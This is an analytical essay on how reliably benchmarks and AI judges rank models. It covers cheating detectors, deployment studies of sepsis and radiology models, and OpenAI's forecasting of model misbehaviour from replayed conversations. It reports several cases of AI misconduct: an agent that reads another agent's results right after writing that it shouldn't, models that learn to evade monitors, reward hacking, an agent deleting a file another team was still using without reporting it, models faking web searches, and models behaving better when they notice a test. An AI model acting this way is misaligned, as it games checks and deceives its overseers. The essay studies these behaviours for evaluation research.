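Some models may have learned to hide what they do. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may be inadvertently training models to cover their tracks, because evading a monitor can be the most efficient way to earn a reward. Other models make detection easy. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on CheatBench, describes a run in which Claude Opus failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's results. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at the file or copy it, then read it a second later. A judge that reads the log should catch that run, but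 would have much less evidence if the model had opened the file without comment.

How blatantly a model cheats may affect a detector's error rates more than any of the factors above. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which an agent could easily write the expected answers into its code or edit the test files. They compared an AI judge with human review and found it highly effective in unambiguous cases. The same judge could have quite different error rates on a model whose cheating is mostly ambiguous. METR worked in less controlled conditions and reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that both its methods for finding runs with cheating, one of which used another model, had very high false-positive rates. When the false-positive rate f is high overall, it can differ more between models.

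### Combining a detector with a small labelled sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that does not rely on error rates from other data. The tester runs the detector on many of a model's runs, has people label a small random sample of them, and uses the sample to measure how far off the detector is for that model.

Suppose the detector flags 4.54% of 10,000 runs by model B. People label 500 of the 10,000 and find cheating in ten. The detector had flagged eight of those ten, along with 15 of the 490 honest runs.

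1. The detector overcounted by 15 − 2 = 13 runs in 500, or 2.6 points.
2. The corrected estimate is 4.54 − 2.6 = 1.94%, close to the true 2%.

Because the labels come from B's own runs, the estimate is right on average whatever errors the detector makes on B. If we estimate A's rate the same way, we can compare the two models even if the detector's errors differ greatly between them.

However, the basic method can be less precise than ignoring the detector. In this example its standard error is about 0.8 points, while estimating the share of cheating from only the 500 labelled runs gives a standard error of about 0.6. The detector raises so many false alarms that correcting for them adds more noise than the extra runs remove. A later version, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), multiplies the detector's contribution by a weight chosen from the data, so a useless detector gets a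 weight near zero. For B the best weight is about 0.35, which reduces the standard error to 0.5 points.

The number of labels the detector saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its flags and the true labels. With plenty of unlabelled runs and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the labels alone, so the tester needs only that fraction of the labels for the same precision. ρ² is 0.27 for B and 0.60 for A, on which the detector makes fewer false alarms. The tester would need about 580 labelled runs per model without the detector, and about 300 with it, to make the 2-point gap between A and B twice its standard error.

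Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were smaller than that.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and the judge marks the model's answer wrong whenever it disagrees. At best, the two never make the same mistake. The judge then correctly rejects the model's wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, but also rejects another 10% that were right. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 180 labels alone. If the model and judge become more accurate together, that 180 rises towards 200 but never reaches it. At worst, they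 make exactly the same mistakes, so the judge approves every answer and its verdicts give no information about which ones are wrong.

A weaker model can be a good judge of whether a stronger one cheated, because seeing in a log that an agent opened an answer key is easier than solving the task. But when cheating is rare, even a better-than-chance detector can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if it is wrong about a model's runs at least as often as the model cheats. For a model that cheats in 1% of its runs, the detector has to be right more than 99% of the time to do better. Developers are likely to meet this standard least often on the best-behaved models.

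### Reporting results from AI judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the judge's two error rates against human labels, using the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the raw flagged rate, and giving a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the main test and the measured error rates. It also proposes a way to divide the labelling effort between the two classes. This method is clearly better than reporting the raw flagged rate, but it helps a ranking only if the tester measures the error rates separately for each model, for the reason given above.

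When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched old evaluation records for cheating, people checked every case of successful cheating that it reported. The centre warned that its tool could still have missed cases, and that its figures reflect what the tool detected and are not an absolute claim about how any model behaves.

If human reviewers check every flag and judge each one correctly, f falls to zero and q = πs. The ratio of two models' flagged rates is then the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their sensitivities. If the tool catches one model's cheating half as often as another's, the first model's cheating rate relative to the second's will appear to be half its true value. NIST's approach suits models that rarely cheat, because there are few flags to read and false alarms are the larger danger, but it helps much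 less with models that cheat often.

The report should also include the wording of the task. In the June 2025 test with the Claude judge, simple changes to the prompt affected how the models behaved. The paper recommends choosing prompts with care and checking whether the results hold when the prompts are reworded. Correcting for the judge's errors would not remove this effect, because changing the prompt changes the true rates themselves.

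Such details matter because companies act on these comparisons. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, and when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. A new version may write longer responses than the old one or explain its actions less, and either change could affect how often the judge errs. Before accepting a small improvement, one would want to know that the judge's error rates were the same for both versions.

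### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

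The tracker's front page defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Neither the page nor Faisal's report specifies whether a program, an AI judge or a person decides that an agent has cheated, though the method affects how often that decision is wrong. A program can check whether an agent edited the scoring file, probably with few errors on any model, but other cases take more judgement. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. An agent might do that to pass the check, or it might not have noticed that the file was in use. If the grader counts honest mistakes as cheating, f will be higher for models that make more of them.

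Without the error rates, we can still work out how large a difference would change the order. Suppose the detector is equally sensitive to both models' cheating. The order reverses when the false-positive rate of the model that looks worse exceeds the other's by more than

gap in flagged rates / (1 − π)

where π is the true rate of the model that looks better. The table assumes that the detector catches all cheating and makes no false alarms on the model that looks better.

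| Looks better | Looks worse | Gap | Difference in f that reverses them | Share of the worse model's flags that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 0.3 | 0.3 points | 27% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 3.3 points | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 6.1 | 6.6 points | 43% |
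| Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 4.5 | 5.2 points | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 42.9 | 46.6 points | 84% |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 24.2 points | 19% |

A difference of three to five points in f could therefore reverse the order of Astra and Fable, or of Fable and Neon, but it could not move Grok or Gemini 3.8 Flash near the top of the list. No plausible difference in false alarms would change the broad division between models that seldom cheat and models that cheat about half the time or more.

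The order of some close pairs would be uncertain even with perfect grading. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% rate as Fable. If Fable's interval is about as wide, and Neon's is a little wider because its rate is higher, the 3.9-point gap between Fable and Neon is less than 1.5 standard errors.

False alarms near the top of the list would take little work to rule out. Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats make 125 runs, or a few times that if most scenarios have several variants. On 125 runs, Fable would have about five flagged runs and Neon about ten, which one person could read in a day. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, so the company or a reviewer it trusts would have to do the reading. Missed cheating is harder to check but less of a concern among these models. If there were no false alarms,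 Astra would actually cheat more often than Fable only if the detector's catch rate for Astra were less than a fifth of its catch rate for Fable.

The absolute rates matter as well as the order. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that the rate to aim for is very close to 0%, because agents have such chances to cheat many times a day. If the detector had a false-positive rate of 2% on a model's runs, that model would score 2% even if it never cheated. Astra's score of 0.8% suggests that false positives are rare on its runs, because a detector that flags cheating runs at least as often as honest ones can't, chance aside, flag a smaller share of all runs than its false-positive rate. We can't infer the false-positive rate on other models from Astra's score.

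At the bottom of the list, the detector's sensitivity matters most. Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash would change places if the detector caught 95% of Gemini's cheating and less than 77% of Grok's, which is possible but a large difference for one detector. In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues found the opposite order, with cheating rates of 78% for Grok 4.7 and 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A much smaller difference in sensitivity would reverse that result, such as the judge catching 95% of Grok's cheating and 91% of Gemini's. If the two rankings disagree because of detector error rather than the difference in tasks, CheatBench's is more likely to be wrong.

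## What records from deployed systems show

The evidence so far comes from data that researchers gathered for a test. Records from a deployed system cover the inputs it actually receives, and sometimes what happens to people afterwards. They are less helpful for ranking models, because an organisation usually runs one system at a time. If a hospital's alarm misses a patient, the records don't show whether another alarm would have caught the case.

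A system's own decisions can also affect which cases get labels. A bank finds out whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. Suppose its current model rejects 2,000 applicants and a rival model would have accepted 500 of them. The bank can't tell from its records whether the rival was right about those 500, although they matter most for comparing the two models. An organisation can partly address this problem by running a second system alongside the live one without acting on its output, or by assigning users to systems at random.

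### Why systems do worse in use

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

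Part of the gap arises because Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Timing also matters. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. If a test counts these late scores, the model gets credit for detecting cases that doctors already suspect. Another model that ignored antibiotics and gave earlier warnings could rank lower on that test and still be more useful on the ward.

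Patients also differ between hospitals. A later study of nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

Differences in prevalence can give a model a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals they had trained on. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH.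 With the two sets pooled, sorting the X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.86. The networks could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, so they could have used this shortcut. Fomin's attack-only datasets offered prompt classifiers a similar shortcut, but this one arose in ordinary hospital records.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had matched eye specialists on stored photographs. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. But in the first six months there, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often had to take the pictures in rooms they couldn't darken.

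Rejections of this kind can change a ranking. Suppose system A accepts 79% of photographs and is right on 95% of those, while system B accepts 95% and is right on 91% of those. A would rank higher on a benchmark of clean photographs, but in the clinic it would give a correct answer for only 75% of patients, compared with 86% for B.

Some nurses also changed how they worked, discouraging patients from joining the study because a referral could mean a long journey to a hospital. The patients who took part may therefore have differed from those the clinics normally saw, and this difference would not be visible in the system's output.

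None of these studies compared rival products, so they explain why performance falls without showing whether the order changes.

### Two sepsis models at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version issued the alerts while the old one calculated scores in the background. The table gives results for the new version.

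| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. Its performance varied a great deal between sites, though, and a threshold from one would work badly at another. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan would have to lower it to 14 to catch the same share.

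The comparison works only because both versions scored the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, so its best result was higher than the new version's worst. A buyer who had read one paper on each version, from different hospitals, could easily have concluded that the old one was better. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that some other sepsis models have higher published AUCs than Epic's new version. Many of those figures come from other hospitals, and the new version's AUC varies by 0.10 between sites, so the published figures are weak evidence about which model is best.

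Published AUCs may also differ in whether they count hospital stays or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version's AUC was 0.86 when each stay counted once, but 0.62 when each score counted separately. The choice also changes the order of the sites in the four-system study, where Emory has a higher AUC than Oregon by stay (0.90 versus 0.85) but a lower one by individual score over the whole hospitalisation (0.76 versus 0.79).

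The test favoured the new version. Each health system had tuned it on local records beforehand, so the study compares a locally tuned model with an older general one. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the new version was also trained on labels from Sepsis-3, the same clinical definition that the researchers used to mark the results. This second advantage is fair if Sepsis-3 is closer than billing codes to what hospitals care about.

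A more awkward problem is that only the new version's alerts reached doctors. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could help turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Suppose two equally good models each catch 180 of 300 sepsis cases among 10,000 patients, and each also raises 1,000 false alarms. The live model's alerts lead doctors to test and treat 50 of the patients it flagged wrongly, who then count as having sepsis. The silent model flagged only five of those 50. The live model now appears to catch 230 of 350 cases (66%), and the silent one 185 (53%).

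In this example the sepsis rate rises from 3% to 3.5%. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for such a rise and found no significant change from historical rates, so an effect this large is unlikely. They could still have missed a smaller effect, or a change in which patients received the label while the total stayed the same.

The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the new version doesn't give reliable scores for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them all as missed would lower the new version's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. The old version has no such restriction, so the comparison omits patients for whom the old version might have had an advantage. However, an alert gives little advance warning when a patient arrives with sepsis or is about to develop it, so the exclusion probably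 matters less than it would seem from the drop in sensitivity.

I still expect the new version to be better at most hospitals that tune it locally, because its lead held at four quite different health systems.

The higher-ranked version isn't necessarily a good alarm. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The two versions also come from the same company, four years apart, which makes them easier to rank than two current rivals.

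### Malware tested in time order

Security researchers can imitate deployment by training a malware detector on old programs and testing it on newer ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) did this in *TESSERACT* with about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained on the first year and tested on the next two.

Earlier tests had often mixed apps from different years, so a detector could train on kinds of malware that didn't yet exist when some of the test apps appeared. Many also contained a far larger share of malware than is realistic, which can change how detectors rank by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Suppose detector A catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps, while B catches 88% and wrongly flags 1%. A has the higher F1 when malware is common, but B does when it is rare.

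| Share of malware in the test | A's F1 | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

At 10%, A's extra false alarms cost it the lead.

*TESSERACT* re-tested three published detectors. MaMaDroid, which models the sequence of an app's function calls, had the best published result, an F1 of up to 0.99. Over the two test years it came last by a wide margin. A neural network came first, slightly ahead of Drebin, a linear classifier. The published scores came from different collections of apps, so comparing them with the re-test doesn't cleanly show how the ranking of the three changed. The result for the top two is more informative, because the neural network used the same kind of features as Drebin. By Hand's argument, the simpler method should have aged better, but here it didn't.

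### Offline gains and live trials

A live trial assigns users to one of two models at random, so a change in season or customers can't explain a difference between the models' results. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) compares the results of such trials at the travel site Booking.com with the models' scores on stored data. Each of the 23 comparisons was between a new model and one already shown to be valuable. The correlation between the gain in score on stored data and the gain in the business measure in the trial was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27.

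This rules out a strong relationship among these models, but not a weak one. The models in each pair were also hard to tell apart. Suppose a new model changes what 5% of visitors see and raises bookings among them by 4%. Total bookings then rise by only 0.2%. If 5% of visitors normally book, a trial would need about 76 million visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Noise in the trials would therefore make any real correlation look weaker than it is.

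Bernardi and colleagues offer other explanations that would still apply with more visitors. A model may already be good enough that further accuracy has no commercial value. Very accurate predictions can unsettle customers. And a model may get better at predicting a proxy, such as clicks, without producing more of the bookings the company wants. The offline ranking could then be correct, but for the wrong label, as with Epic's billing codes.

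Booking.com's researchers recommend treating offline scores as a health check. That makes sense for a company with enough traffic to run trials, since a model with a terrible offline score probably has a fault. But the comparison covers only models that Booking.com thought worth trying on customers, so it doesn't show that offline scores are useless for telling good models from bad ones.

### Benchmark scores and office work

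The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI models' capabilities. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra averaged 65%. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

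People grade the work against a rubric. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of rubric items that the model's work meets, and explains that Epoch would reject or send back even work that scores 65%. The October round used 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led that round with 65% each.

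Eleven tasks is a small sample. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 9 points, and a 17-point lead would be just under two standard errors. The choice of tasks can also change the ranking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Fable had scored 100% on that task and Astra 60%, including it would have turned their October tie into a three- or four-point lead for Fable.

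These tasks are close to the work Epoch wants done, so it has good reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for that work despite the tie on the index. Others have less reason to rely on the result, because the tasks all come from one office. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, although it finds the model bad at software engineering. A law firm has no obvious reason to trust Epoch's ranking over this one.

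Keeping the test tasks private can also change how models rank. GDPval is a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, and the company Mercor has built an extended version with private tasks.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

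Fable 5 moves from last to first, and Kendall's tau between the two columns is −0.2. The other four models are within 1.5 points of one another on the public version, so changes in their order mean little, but Fable's move is harder to dismiss. Developers may have prepared their models for the public tasks, or the new tasks may suit Fable better.

Paid freelance projects provide a check on one of these pairs. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, and Opus 4.8 did so on 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 also ranks above Opus 4.8 on Mercor's version, but below it on the public one.

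The software around a model can matter as much as the tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal errands such as handling emails, calendars and bills. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in an agent program called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of program, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38% in Claude Code. That gap is about as large as the one between Fable and Astra on Epoch's tasks, so a company comparing models should run them in the program its staff will use.

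## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

Anyone who compares two rankings after seeing both can choose, perhaps without noticing, the measure, period and cases that make them agree. Suppose a benchmark doesn't predict how models behave in use, and a researcher tries ten ways of comparing it with the real results. If each has an independent 10% chance of looking good by luck, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. A forecaster who fixes the predictions, categories and scoring rule before seeing any outcomes can't choose the comparison afterwards. A registered forecast also stays on record if it fails, whereas a disappointing comparison may never be published.

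*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT, and compares the forecasts with the rates after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
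2. Cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages, discarding the old model's reply and everything later.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list. Then have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, check the replies for each kind on the list.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

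The share of replies that a grader flags in step 4 is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. The prompts come from real users, so they differ from the ones the new model will receive only to the extent that people's use of ChatGPT changes between releases.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate speech or encouragement of delusions, and the other nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The sample left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

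### Predicting which model would behave worse

A forecast that hate speech will become more common is also a forecast that the new model will rank below the old one on hate speech. Williams and colleagues simulated both models and compared the two simulated rates, so a bias that affected both equally would cancel out.

They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. The test covers nine of the categories, so there were 27 comparisons across the three changes of model.

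| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

When the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes. On small changes, neither method did much better than guessing.

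The gap between 92% and 54% overstates how often Challenging Prompts ranked two models in the wrong order. Three of its six failures were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test predicted no change. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. The extremism rates are also very uncertain. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 replies, for example, comes from about two cases.

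The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes; they simulated the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, each method correctly predicted the direction of seven of the nine changes. The simulation was right on all four large changes and three of the five small ones, while Challenging Prompts was right on two of the large changes and all five small ones. These results are much weaker evidence for the simulation than the headline figures suggest.

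Before release, a developer can see which rates the simulation forecasts will change by at least 1.5-fold, but not which rates actually will. Going by the published rates, the simulation forecast a change that large in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in ten of them. It also got the direction right in ten of the other 15. A large forecast change is therefore worth taking seriously, but a small one is little help in telling which model will be worse.

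### Predicting the rates

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The median error across all the releases was also a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

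Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that copy GPT-5.2's rates.

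Copying the old rates was also a baseline in the registered test. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases. They predicted that the simulation would have the better average score, but its average was slightly worse, although it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates had hardly changed, so copying them was nearly right, while the simulation introduced errors of its own. When the researchers compared the sizes of the errors instead, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9.

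This failure matters less than it might seem when the goal is to rank models. A forecast of no change predicts all the same rates for the old and new models, so it can be accurate about rates without helping to identify which model is worse.

The second registered prediction was that the simulation would beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected mistakes in the baselines. The table gives the p-value for each prediction at each stage. A low value means luck alone would rarely make the simulation look so much better.

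| Version | Better than the old rates | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release support neither prediction at the 5% level. One later correction fixed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which the researchers had mistyped as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. The mistake had made the old rates look like a much worse guide than they were. Without the registrations, readers might have seen only the last row. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, because they had seen the outcomes by then.

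The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2's actual rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was a fall to 1.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's rate and 21 times the forecast.

The simulation was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it in a simulation of that release. But finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence that the search would find rarer ones. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

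### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 itself.

- They compared the rates in this simulation with GPT-5.4's real rates. The model and the conversations match, so a difference beyond chance comes from the simulated environment.
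- They then compared it with the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the environment match, so a difference beyond chance comes from the conversations.

The two errors multiply. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the real rate. The final error is 25%, smaller than either 50% error, because the two partly cancel.

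The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error (21/2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed.

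Tools are harder to handle because a web search may return different results a month later, and an unreleased coding agent could do real damage if it acted on live systems. For coding agents at OpenAI, the team therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

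The small error from changed conversations is encouraging for ranking models on recent data, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same when a new model can do things that its predecessor couldn't. Rates also varied over time within a single release, and the median variation was larger than that between neighbouring releases, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the variation within a release. Two models with similar rates could easily swap ranks depending on which weeks the conversations come from.

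The simulation has since improved. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in July, the company replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold. But it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. A developer who wants to check a forecast has to keep the old measuring procedure running until the outcomes are known.

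In the same report, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with 40% more disallowed sexual content and 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. OpenAI tested for changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for testing several categories. With about ten categories, roughly one would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

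### Using old public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Replaying these conversations identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of about 0.28. This is significantly better than guessing, but weak support for choosing a model. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

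*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ranked five OpenAI models within each of 18 categories. The average Spearman correlation between the WildChat ranking and the real one was 0.57. Six categories that the paper linked to work with tools, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. People rarely asked chatbots to do such work when WildChat was collected, so the data contain few situations where a model could misbehave in these ways.

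Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging long artificial conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour from a model. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.93.

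The agreement is notable because Petri is a competing method from a rival company. But neither ranking is a forecast, and nobody compared them with how often the other companies' models misbehave in use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. Some of the agreement may also come from separating older models from newer ones, since the two sets of scores followed similar trends over time. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs of models, but both judges come from OpenAI and could both be lenient towards its models.

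### When a model notices the test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The test then differs from real use in a way that affects the behaviour it is meant to measure. Testing a classifier on X-rays doesn't have this problem, because an X-ray doesn't change when a hospital uses it in a test.

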